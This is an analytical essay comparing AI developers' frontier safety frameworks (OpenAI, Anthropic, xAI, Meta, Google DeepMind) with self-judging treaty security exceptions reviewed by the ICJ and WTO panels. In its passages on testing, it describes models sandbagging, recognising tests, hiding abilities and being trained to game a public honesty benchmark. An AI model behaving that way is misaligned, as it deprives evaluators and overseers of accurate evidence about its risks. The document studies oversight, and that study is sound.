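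These documents assign powers to offices, but the quality of a determination also depends on the staff who do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. The Preparedness Framework refers to the people who develop tests simply as "our team", so it leaves unclear how much such a change would matter.

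Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has internal governance bodies approve safeguards, and Meta's 2025 framework has a company leadership team decide whether to release a model.

### How much of a threshold an outsider could check

The clearest objective criterion in any of these frameworks is one xAI adopted in August 2025, which made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK first establishes what a model gives as the truth without pressure, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. xAI still chooses which version of a model to test and with which settings. But if xAI measured 40 per cent and an outside group measured 60, they would be disagreeing about a measurement they could repeat.

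A precise rule can still be a bad one. Under xAI's rule, a model could lie in four out of ten of these tests and pass. xAI uses this threshold as a safeguard against losing control of a model, but it is doubtful that a benchmark of this kind provides much evidence about that risk. A developer could also train a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it more honest elsewhere. xAI's threshold leaves less to the developer's judgment than most do, but only by using something easier to measure than the danger itself.

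Most other thresholds mix a few checkable facts with words that call for judgement.

| Threshold | What an outsider could check | What the developer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" AI self-improvement | Whether a new generation of models took a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for several months | What counts as a generation, and as equal progress |
| OpenAI, "High" biological and chemical | The comparison with tools available in 2021 | Whether the help to novices is "meaningful" |
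| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapons | The kind of user, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree | Whether the model can "significantly help", and how bad the weapon could be |
| Anthropic, automated research | The doubling, and the past rate of progress | The expected rate, and what caused the change |
| Meta, "high" risk (2025) | Very little | Whether the model gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe |

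An auditor could almost apply OpenAI's self-improvement threshold. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. An auditor with access to training dates could calculate the speed-up. It would be harder to decide whether two later models are as far apart in capability as o1 and o3 were, since the older tests may no longer distinguish between them.

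Fixed baselines help too. OpenAI compares new models with the tools of 2021, so it has to count all the progress since then. If it compared each model only with the previous one, it could find every step small and never reach a threshold. For its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, outsiders know what to measure from, but the developer still decides how much help from a model is too much.

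OpenAI's two frameworks specify how large a harm must be, but not how likely it must be before OpenAI treats a model as dangerous. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower bar, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Anyone could apply these numbers after a disaster, but without a stated probability they don't determine whether a model should be treated as dangerous beforehand.

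The Frontier Governance Framework also describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but it defines them in words. The middle tier, for example, covers models that give small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing bottlenecks to cyberattacks. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, and describes its approach there as exploratory.

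### Safeguards, and when the developer may reduce them

The power to judge safeguards can matter more than the power to judge capabilities. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached its "Critical" level, the Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards and controls should be. OpenAI will write the standard, so it will also decide what ends the halt. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring together new safeguards for its research and its products.

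OpenAI's framework also contains something close to a treaty exception. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it can "rigorously confirm" what has happened. Three conditions apply:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
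- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The words "we assess" appear only in the condition about overall risk. The public can see whether OpenAI has made an announcement, and an outside expert could at least partly compare the two companies' safeguards. The drafting therefore resembles the middle reading of GATT Article XXI, in which the state has discretion over one phrase and a reviewer can check the rest. An outsider can check more here than with most of the thresholds, but no one has the authority to rule that OpenAI has not met the conditions.

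### An Anthropic threshold rewritten as Article XXI

Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves less to a reviewer. Article XXI frees a state from duties, whereas a threshold brings duties into effect, so the sentence has to turn round. Rewritten in the style of the trade agreement, the threshold would read roughly like this:

Anthropic's policy does not require it to take its planned measures for automated research unless it considers that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

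In Article XXI, lawyers can argue over whether "it considers" applies to the listed circumstances, such as war or traffic in arms. In Anthropic's policy, the verb comes before both conditions and clearly governs them. The natural reading of the policy is therefore the broadest one, which Schill and Briese rejected for the treaty clause they examined.

Anthropic defines the second condition in more detail, but most of the definition calls for further judgement. The company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, rather than other factors such as more staff or computing power. Progress must also seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

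A reviewer who accepted all this discretion could still check four things. One is whether Anthropic considered everything its definition covers, including progress that it expects but has not yet seen. Another is the arithmetic, because Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which together make a ninefold gain:

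- normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
- year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

A company that waited only for an eighteenfold gain (twice nine) would be using a much lower bar than Anthropic's. A company that checked whether its researchers were twice as productive would also be measuring the wrong thing, because doubling research does not necessarily double progress.

The reviewer should also be able to check the historical comparison, which must cover at least three generations of models, against Anthropic's records. The reviewer could then compare the company's stated expectations with its internal forecasts. If staff were planning for a doubling while the company reported that it expected none, that would be strong evidence against the determination.

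The reviewer could not settle how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, because nobody can observe that, and two careful people could disagree after examining the same records. The review would therefore mostly check whether Anthropic was honest, used its own definition and gave reasons that fit the evidence. This is close to good-faith review, although the policy never uses the term.

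Even a clear finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have limited consequences. Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even teams backed by leading states could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and regular tests of how its models behave. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, so a reviewer would have to judge the company against its own plan.

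Anthropic's judgements also partly control the access that outsiders need to examine them. Anthropic must complete a full outside review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the risk. A model counts as highly capable if "we [Anthropic] conclude" that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The condition about missing information contains an objective standard, a "reasonable external safety researcher", but the scaling officer, chief executive, board or trust judges whether the condition applies. The trust can avoid this problem by requesting an outside review itself.

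Lauterpacht argued that a party has no obligation if it has discretion over everything it promised. Anthropic's discretion does not go that far. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, disclose every redaction, and share the full report with at least 200 employees, whatever it concludes about a threshold. Breaches of these duties are easy to see. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes its October 2024 admission that it completed a round of tests three days late. It could identify the delay only because the policy then set a three-month interval. But these duties mostly require the company to test and explain itself, and they don't limit how much risk it may take.

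### Why test results seldom settle the matter

Developers also use discretion in interpreting test results. OpenAI's process begins with automated tests, and the company decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Such a score does not settle the question. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can then decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a closer investigation, such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

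OpenAI cannot ask a model to help build a real biological weapon, so it tests parts of the task. Its tests cover five stages, from the original idea to the weapon's release, and include questions on how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. A model that cannot answer these questions probably cannot guide a novice through the whole process, but even one that can may be unable to do so, because the novice also needs materials, practical skill and many correct steps in a row. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

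Tests of this kind are most useful while models fail them. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, the test is saturated and can no longer rule anything out. Google's older set of hacking problems was close to that point for Gemini 3 Pro, so Google learned more from the newer, harder set. Developers can keep writing harder tests, but these take time and still only approximate the capability in question, though more closely. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

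Low scores can also mislead, because testers may not have drawn out a model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, though it believed the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. This is prudent, but it makes it harder to conclude from a low score that a model is below a threshold, because a lower bound doesn't show what the model cannot do.

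Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would be well short of a threshold when the company declared it safe. Anthropic later concluded that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be, and it replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates. This left the size of the buffer to the company's judgement as well.

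Models may also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging when it is strategic. To address this, OpenAI's framework requires either better ways to draw out the model's abilities or a cautious estimate of how well it could have done. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. More testing of the same kind would not necessarily reveal either problem.

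Some thresholds concern things that no test of a model could measure. OpenAI gives nuclear weapons a lower priority in its framework partly because it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast the whole field is progressing and why, which involves companies, computing power and staff as much as any model.

The evidence is often inconclusive, so a developer must decide how to treat a model when it cannot tell whether the model meets a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Treating "cannot rule out" like a positive finding puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which should bear it if the possible harm is severe. The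 Frontier Governance Framework reports that OpenAI has done this in the past, "out of an abundance of caution", but does not promise that OpenAI will do so again.

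## How courts and panels review a self-judged decision for good faith

International courts began to review self-judged decisions for good faith only recently. The ICJ avoided the question in its three early cases about self-judging reservations and first answered it in 2008. WTO panels began such reviews in 2019.

A court that reviews a self-judged decision for good faith examines the state's reasons for the decision, not whether it was correct. Suppose a treaty lets a state close its ports to foreign ships if "it considers" this necessary for public health. The court would ask which disease the government feared, whether it had any reason to fear it, and whether closing ports could help. It would not decide for itself, from the medical evidence, whether the closure was necessary. A cautious government would therefore pass even if most doctors disagreed with it, but one that closed its ports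 to a single country's ships the day after a quarrel over fishing would find the court's questions much harder to answer.

Lawyers base this kind of review on two rules. The first is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to interpret and perform their treaties in good faith. In its 1997 judgment on Hungary's abandoned dam, the ICJ explained that this means applying a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be achieved. A state that invoked an exception only to escape an agreement it regretted would break this rule, even if the exception's wording covered its action.

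The other rule comes from how national courts control officials. An official may use a discretionary power only for the purpose the law granted it for. A mayor who may close streets for public safety may not close one to ruin a café owner who campaigned against him. French lawyers call this *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power, and other legal systems have similar doctrines. The mayor misuses the power even if he tells no lies and sincerely thinks the café owner deserves it. A decision can therefore pass a test of honesty and still break this rule.

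Schill and Briese propose that international courts borrow the methods that courts in France, Germany, the United States and the Commonwealth already use to review officials' discretionary decisions. A court would mostly enforce procedural limits and would not weigh the national interest against the interest in cooperation. In their view, a self-judging clause leaves a dispute within a court's jurisdiction but changes the standard of review, meaning how closely the court examines the decision.

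### The French file on Bernard Borrel

Bernard Borrel, a French magistrate working at Djibouti's Ministry of Justice, died in Djibouti in 1995. The Djiboutian authorities concluded that he had killed himself and closed their investigation in 2003. But a French investigation pointed to possible links between his death and senior Djiboutian officials. In November 2004, after reopening its case, Djibouti formally asked for the French file, which ran to 35 volumes. It relied on the two countries' 1986 treaty on criminal investigations, under which each owes the other "the widest measure" of help.

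France at first seemed willing. In January 2005, a senior official at the French justice ministry wrote that he had asked for a copy of the file to reach Djibouti by the end of February. But the decision belonged to the investigating judge, Sophie Clément, and on 8 February she refused, relying on the treaty's self-judging clause about security and other essential interests. The file contained French intelligence notes that ministries had declassified for her use. She wrote that giving them to a foreign government would endanger French agents and seriously compromise France's fundamental interests.

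Djibouti did not receive this explanation. In June 2005, the French ambassador wrote only that France was "not in a position to comply" with the request. Djibouti applied to the ICJ in January 2006, and in July France voluntarily agreed to let the court hear the dispute.

France argued that the clause left the decision to its exclusive discretion. Djibouti accepted that this discretion was wide but argued that France had to use it reasonably and in good faith, because otherwise the court would have to repeat whatever France had decided. At the hearings, France's counsel conceded that the rules against abuse of rights and misuse of power might be relevant.

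In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), usually known as *Djibouti v. France*, the ICJ agreed with Djibouti that although the treaty gave France "a very considerable discretion", France had to exercise it in good faith. The court therefore examined whether France's reasons for refusing Djibouti's request were among those the treaty allowed, and whether the person who refused had the authority to do so under French law.

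France passed both checks. A Paris appeal court had ruled in 2006 that the decision was the investigating judge's alone, and the ICJ accepted that ruling. It then found that Clément's reasons fell within the clause. The judges upheld the refusal, although they noticed that Clément had not explained why she could not send the file with the sensitive pages removed. France claimed only later, in its arguments to the court, that the intelligence material ran through the whole file.

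The court never saw the file. Djibouti had asked, as a fallback, for an order that France hand over the file with certain pages removed. The judges replied that they could not have written such an order anyway, because they did not know what the file contained. They had therefore accepted France's good faith without knowing how sensitive the notes were. This is consistent with the standard of review, which left France to assess the danger, but an equally well-written false account would probably have passed too.

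France lost because it breached a separate duty, in Article 17 of the treaty, to give reasons for any refusal. The ambassador's letter gave none. France said that it had sent a fuller letter on 31 May 2005, but it could not prove this, so the court disregarded that letter. Even the fuller letter only cited the clause, and the court held that France owed at least a brief explanation. Giving reasons lets a state show its good faith and helps the other state see whether a different request might succeed. France could not cure the breach by revealing its reasons during the lawsuit, two years after the refusal.

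The judges found this breach unanimously, but it had almost no consequences for France. They treated the two duties as distinct, so France could rely on the security clause even though it had not given its reasons. They ordered no remedy beyond the finding because the reasons had since become public.

In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Yusuf*, Yusuf objected that a refusal without reasons has no legal effect. Djibouti had appointed him to the court for this case, and he alone voted against rejecting its remaining claims. The majority read the treaty better, because the text does not make the security clause conditional on giving reasons. But Yusuf's rule would have worked better in practice, because under the majority's rule a state that does not expect a lawsuit loses very little by giving no reasons.

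### How Judge Keith would have reviewed the refusal

Keith (2008), in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, agreed with the outcome but thought the court should have examined Clément's reasons more closely. He asked whether she had used the power for its proper purpose, and found three problems:

- She wrote that Djibouti's investigation appeared to be an abuse of process, and mentioned that a Djiboutian official had ignored a French summons. Neither point concerned French security.
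- She knew the intelligence notes but did not assess what harm any of them would cause in Djibouti's hands.
- She did not consider sending part of the file or inviting Djibouti to ask for less. The notes came to about 50 pages, and the defence minister had not opposed a partial transfer.

France's counsel told the court that the notes had influenced the entire file, but admitted he had not seen them. Keith concluded that France had not yet made a lawful decision on the request. He would still have denied Djibouti the remedies it wanted, largely because, after the ambassador's letter, Djibouti had done nothing to find out why France had refused or to get the refusal reversed.

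Keith's method is more useful than the majority's. The majority did little more than check that France had named a permitted reason, which any competent lawyer can supply. Keith checked whether France had relied on irrelevant reasons or neglected alternatives, and an outsider can often find such faults in the decision itself. For example, he could tell without seeing the secret notes that 50 pages were a small part of 35 volumes.

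### How the WTO panel reviewed Russia's transit restrictions

When Ukraine challenged Russia's restrictions on lorries and trains at the WTO, Russia argued that the panel lost jurisdiction as soon as Russia invoked Article XXI, the security exception. The United States, taking part as an interested member, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the matter "non-justiciable", meaning that no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers its security to require. The panel rejected both arguments in *Russia* (2019), the first WTO report to interpret the exception. The WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for security cases, so the panel had to interpret Article XXI like any other provision.

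The panel divided the decision under Article XXI(b) as follows:

1. The panel decides whether the action falls within one of the listed circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations.
2. The state says which essential security interest it is protecting, in enough detail to show that the interest is genuine.
3. The panel asks whether the measure could plausibly protect that interest.
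4. The state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

The panel treated the listed circumstances as objective elements, partly because the list would otherwise limit nothing. It also pointed to the WTO agreements' purpose of making trade secure and predictable. If a state could declare an emergency whenever it wished, its obligations would depend on "a mere expression" of its own will. Lauterpacht had raised much the same objection against France's whole declaration, but the panel used it to choose a reading under which Article XXI still binds.

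The drafting history supported the same reading. The wording came from an American proposal of July 1947 for the charter of a planned International Trade Organization. Before making it, the American delegation had debated whether each state should interpret the exception for itself. The War Department's representative wanted this, but others feared that some countries would abuse it, and one said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include such an easy escape. The delegation voted against the War Department's position, which was close to what the American government asked the panel to accept seventy years later. Under the position that won, a state would decide only whether its action was necessary.

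#### Whether there was an emergency

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they raise defence, military or public-order concerns.

Russia was reluctant to describe its emergency. It at first referred only to events of 2014, then put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest near a border, refugees, a neighbour losing control of its frontier, and sanctions. The panel asked how closely the hypothetical matched reality. Russia's representative answered that Russia had used a hypothetical because it could not disclose certain information. He also pointed to a report by Ukraine that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east.

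The panel thought this was enough to identify the situation. It then relied on public evidence, including a UN General Assembly resolution that recognised an armed conflict and the sanctions several countries had imposed on Russia. It concluded that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that Russia had introduced all the restrictions while it lasted. The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. A state could therefore benefit from an emergency it had caused, which is an uncomfortable result, but otherwise three trade panelists would have had to rule on who was responsible for the conflict in Ukraine.

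#### What Russia had to say about its interests

Ukraine wanted the panel to define "essential security interests" itself. The panel described them in general terms as interests in protecting a state's territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home, but mostly left each state to decide what these require. But a state must act in good faith, so it may not relabel an ordinary trade interest, such as protecting its dairy farmers, as a security interest to escape its obligations.

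A state must say more about its interests the further its situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order. A government's reasons for controlling its border are easy to see in a war, but if it calls a diplomatic dispute an emergency, the threat is less obvious and it has to explain it more specifically. Russia had never explicitly stated its interests, but the panel found its hints about border security "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was close enough to what the panel called the "hard core" of war. The same hints might well not have been enough in a dispute over fishing rights.

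#### Whether the restrictions could plausibly help

The panel thought the most important application of good faith was to the connection between the measure and the interest. Under the plausibility test, a measure fails if it is so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that the state could not plausibly have adopted it to protect the interest it named. Keith had cited a similar formula from the ICJ's 1948 advisory opinion on admitting new states to the UN. When voting, members could consider any factor they could "reasonably and in good faith" connect with the conditions in the UN Charter.

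Besides requiring the detour through Belarus, Russia's 2016 restrictions banned some goods outright. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the restrictions responded directly to that agreement's entry into force, but called this "only a partial explanation". It considered Ukraine's turn towards the European Union to be connected with the events that led to the emergency.

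An earlier set of restrictions, from 2014, was less directly connected to the emergency. Russia imposed them to stop traders from evading its bans on certain foreign food. Those bans were a response to sanctions that other countries had imposed because of the emergency. The panel accepted this connection too, noting that all the restrictions concerned the movement of Ukrainian goods across Russia during a conflict that affected the Russia-Ukraine border.

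The panel did not ask whether Russia could have protected itself with less harm to trade, because the words "it considers" let Russia judge what was necessary. The exception therefore decided the case in Russia's favor. The panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have made a prima facie case that the restrictions broke the GATT's rules on freedom of transit.

### Invocations that failed

Saudi Arabia was the first state to fail the plausibility test, in a WTO panel report of June 2020. It had cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in 2017, accusing Qatar of supporting terrorism and extremism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was retransmitting the sports channels of beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was not protecting beIN's rights under the WTO's intellectual property agreement. Saudi Arabia invoked that agreement's security exception, which uses the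 same wording as Article XXI.

The panel used the method from Russia's case and accepted that there was an emergency. Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, so beIN could not enforce its rights in Saudi courts. The panel found that this was plausibly a security measure, because Saudi Arabia had a general policy of ending contact between its people and Qataris. But Saudi Arabia had also failed to prosecute beoutQ. The panel could see no security reason for this, since the authorities could have prosecuted it without anyone in Saudi Arabia dealing with beIN or any other Qatari.

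This finding shows that a government can fail even a light test. The panel took Saudi Arabia's policy of breaking with Qatar as given and did not decide how dangerous Qatar was. It still found that one of the two kinds of conduct did nothing to serve that policy.

The United States lost at an earlier step in December 2022. In 2018, it had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, after its Commerce Department found that imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a case. The panels rejected the United States' argument that Article XXI was entirely self-judging. They concluded that the worldwide excess of steel and aluminium capacity that had prompted the tariffs was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations, so they did not need to ask whether tariffs could plausibly protect American security.

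Less than two weeks later, another panel ruled against the United States over Hong Kong. In 2020, the United States had decided that Hong Kong was no longer sufficiently autonomous from mainland China and required goods made there to be marked as coming from China. The panel accepted that the United States and other countries were seriously concerned about events in Hong Kong. But it understood an emergency as something close to a breakdown in relations between states, and it found no emergency because the United States had continued to deal and trade with both Hong Kong and China.

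| Decision under review | Step that decided the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France's refusal to send the Borrel file | Whether the reasons fell within the clause | Upheld, but France breached its duty to give reasons |
| Russia's transit restrictions | Plausibility | Upheld |
| Saudi Arabia's denial of lawyers to beIN | Plausibility | Upheld |
| Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ | Plausibility | Rejected |
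| US tariffs on steel and aluminium | Objective element: no emergency | Rejected |
| US origin marking for Hong Kong | Objective element: no emergency | Rejected |

No government lost because it had described its interests too vaguely, and only one lost on plausibility. Most losses came on the objective element, where both American measures failed without any finding that the United States had been dishonest. Drafting therefore matters a great deal. If the words "it considers" had governed the whole of Article XXI(b), both measures would have gone on to the more lenient steps and might have passed them.

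### Is the test too lenient?

Some critics think Russia passed too easily. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a study of the panel report, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the transit restrictions and concludes that the panel should have assessed them more strictly. It also calls the panel's reasoning about plausibility circular. There does seem to be a problem of this kind, because the panel connected Ukraine's trade policy to the emergency and then treated a response to that policy as a response to the emergency. By that reasoning, Russia could have justified almost any trade restriction on Ukraine after 2014.

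A panel could apply a stricter plausibility test without judging necessity, which the text leaves to the state, although the usual defence of the current test is that a stricter one would turn into a review of necessity. Panels already expect a state to explain its interests more fully when the emergency is far from war. They could also expect it to explain more fully how the measure is connected to those interests when there is good evidence of another motive. Such evidence would not by itself show bad faith, because governments often have several motives at once, and a steelmaker can profit from a tariff that the defence ministry sincerely wants. *Separating the Political from the Economic* leaves open whether panels would, or should, demand more in disputes far from armed conflict. The American cases did not settle this, because they ended before the panels reached plausibility.

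### Is it too vague?

"Plausible" and "remote" are vague, so a government that wants to comply cannot easily tell in advance how remote is too remote. National courts have made similar standards more predictable by deciding many cases, and Schill and Briese's comparison gives international judges a starting point. They can ask, as Keith did, whether an official considered irrelevant matters or ignored an obvious alternative, which are more definite questions than whether a government acted in good faith.

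The objective element is not perfectly clear either. The panel in Russia's case included "heightened tension or crisis" in its definition of an emergency, while the panel in the Hong Kong case required something closer to a breakdown in relations. Under the stricter definition, a government might conclude that escalating a dispute is legally safer than responding with a small measure. Saudi Arabia had cut nearly all ties with Qatar, which made its emergency easy to prove, while the United States had kept trading with Hong Kong and lost. The panels could reply that they were only applying the text, which requires an emergency, not just a serious disagreement.

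### Does it trespass on security judgements?

Governments object that judges lack the secret information and the political responsibility that security decisions require. Keith anticipated this objection in the Borrel case and gave two replies. First, he questioned only whether Clément had used her power for the treaty's purpose, not France's assessment of the danger. Second, the treaty required France to give reasons, which disciplines the person deciding and lets the other state see whether the decision was proper.

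Keith's second reply depends on a clause requiring states to give reasons, which many treaties lack. Article XXI does not expressly require reasons, and its paragraph (a) lets a state withhold security information. Russia relied on that paragraph when it refused to explain itself further. The WTO panel still expected some explanation, because it thought a state acting in good faith must be able to say which interest it is protecting. It could accept very little from Russia because the conflict was public knowledge. If the threat were secret, a panel would have to choose between trusting the government and demanding information that the government may be entitled to withhold.

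A panel intrudes more seriously on a state's judgement when it decides whether an emergency exists, because that question is political as well as factual and the panel answers it without deferring to the state. The best justification is that states accepted this limit when they put the list of circumstances in the treaty, and they can change the wording if they dislike it.

### Scholars who reject good faith as the standard

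Lauterpacht, a leading scholar before he became a judge, rejected good faith as a sufficient limit partly because he thought judges could not find bad faith without examining the merits. The Saudi case is good evidence against this. The panel found a failure of good faith by comparing Saudi Arabia's actions with its stated policy, and it did not have to decide whether that policy was wise.

His concern is stronger when the reviewer cannot see the evidence behind a decision. The Saudi failure was visible because prosecuting pirates clearly required no contact with Qataris. In the Borrel case, the important question was whether the intelligence material appeared throughout all 35 volumes, and only someone who had read the file could answer it. The ICJ had to rely on the government's word, although the government's own lawyer had not read the notes.

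## Invocations that nobody challenged and rulings that nobody enforced

The GATT came into force in 1948, but no dispute produced a reasoned ruling on what its security exception allowed until a panel interpreted it in 2019. Governments had invoked the exception many times by then, and others had often objected.

The drafters did not count on rulings to prevent abuse. In July 1947, the Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" meant and suggested that the phrase might be "a very big loophole", according to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article. The chairman replied that the "atmosphere" inside the planned International Trade Organization would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse. Pinchis-Paulsen's *The Making of the GATT Security Exception* quotes an American delegate who privately thought the United States would be such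 an important member that the organisation would have to find in its favour whenever it had a genuine security problem. Another privately doubted that members would ever use the organisation to argue about national security.

The organisation never came into being, because the US Congress refused to ratify its charter. That left the GATT, whose members dealt with complaints at their own meetings and normally acted by consensus. A government accused of breaking the rules could therefore delay a panel, limit what it examined, or stop the other members from adopting the panel's report.

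### From export licences to Helms-Burton

The first dispute arose after the United States tightened its export licensing in 1948 to keep goods that would add to "military potential" out of Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia argued that the exception covers only supplies for a "military establishment", a much narrower category, since almost anything can add to a country's military potential. The United States replied that its controls were highly selective, but it would not name the goods it considered most strategic. Britain's delegate said that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security. In June 1949, seventeen governments voted against the complaint, three abstained, and only Czechoslovakia voted for it.

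This vote is weaker evidence for a self-judging exception than it seems, because the governments voted on the complaint itself. *Article XXI*, an entry in the WTO's disputes database, records that they did so after a proposal for a working party found no support. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* instead treats the vote as a refusal to send the dispute to a panel. If the governments had thought that only the United States could judge its controls, they would have had no reason to vote on whether it had broken its obligations. Cuba's delegate argued that the complaint lacked a factual basis and that the United States had justified its case, both arguments about the merits.

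According to the GATT minutes, Czechoslovakia's delegate warned at the same meeting that governments could also misuse the exception to restrict imports, by claiming that dependence on foreign supplies endangered their security. Sweden made this argument in 1975, when it introduced quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. It said the decline of its shoe industry threatened its plans for supplying the population in a war. Several governments doubted that the GATT allowed the quotas. Sweden claimed to be acting in "the spirit of Article XXI" and offered consultations. Those governments reserved their rights, but nobody asked for a ruling, and Sweden ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977.

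The next dispute followed Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, when the European Communities, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. They said they were exercising "inherent rights", which Article XXI merely reflected, and the European Communities added that such measures needed no notification, justification or approval. Spain accepted that Britain could rely on the exception but doubted that countries outside the conflict could. Canada replied that countries had imposed such sanctions before but had not discussed them in the GATT.

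Argentina asked for a formal interpretation of Article XXI, including whether a country with no part in a conflict could decide for itself that an emergency existed. Consultations on the request failed. In November 1982, the GATT's members instead adopted a decision that governments should be informed "to the fullest extent possible" of measures under the exception, apart from information that paragraph (a) lets a state withhold. It also confirmed that countries affected by such measures kept all their rights under the agreement. The members thus rejected the claim that a government need not tell anyone what it was doing, but left open who could judge whether the exception applied. The decision was meant to apply until members agreed on a formal interpretation, which they have never done.

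In May 1985, the United States banned nearly all trade with Nicaragua and invoked the exception. Nicaragua said it was absurd to claim that such a small country could threaten American security, and asked for a panel. The United States agreed only on condition that the panel "cannot examine or judge the validity of or motivation for" its invocation. The panel therefore found that it could not say whether the United States was meeting its obligations. It could still have ruled on whether the embargo had deprived Nicaragua of benefits it was entitled to expect, which can be a ground for complaint even when no rule has been broken. It chose not to, partly because a ruling would not have required the United States to lift the embargo, and Nicaragua had no trade left to restrict in retaliation.

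Nicaragua then blocked the report, while the United States pressed for its adoption. The ICJ had already ruled, under the two countries' 1956 treaty, that the embargo was not necessary, but the ruling made no difference in the GATT. The United States ended the embargo in March 1990, shortly after Nicaraguans voted out the government it opposed.

New rules in 1989 made it much harder for a defendant to block a panel, and the WTO agreements of 1995 made it practically impossible. The European Communities used the new procedure against the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which the United States passed after Cuba shot down two American civilian aircraft. The act let Americans whose property Cuba had confiscated sue foreign companies that used it. The WTO set up a panel in November 1996, this time with no restriction on what it could examine.

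The United States responded by threatening not to appear. Perez (1998), in *WTO and U.N. Law*, thinks the American threat to invoke the security exception led to a settlement. In April 1997, the European Communities put the case on hold, and the American government agreed to ask Congress for a waiver for European companies. President Clinton was already suspending the right to sue, six months at a time. The panel's authority lapsed in 1998. In 2019, the Trump administration let the lawsuits go ahead.

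### Good faith or convenient silence

Governments could thus have used the exception to escape almost any trade obligation with little risk of an adverse ruling, yet they seldom did. In *The Self-Judging WTO Security Exception*, a Wolters Kluwer post about his 2011 study of state practice, American law professor Roger Alford argues that states have generally invoked the exception in good faith. They may do so because they fear sanctions, accept the rule as legitimate, or benefit from restraint. He adds that governments rarely need the exception because trade law gives them other ways to pursue national aims, such as opting out of normal trade relations with a particular country.

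Two American decisions in 1951 fit this account well. In the first, the United States wanted to end all its trade commitments to Czechoslovakia. Without formally invoking Article XXI, it asked the other members to release both countries from their obligations to each other, and they agreed.

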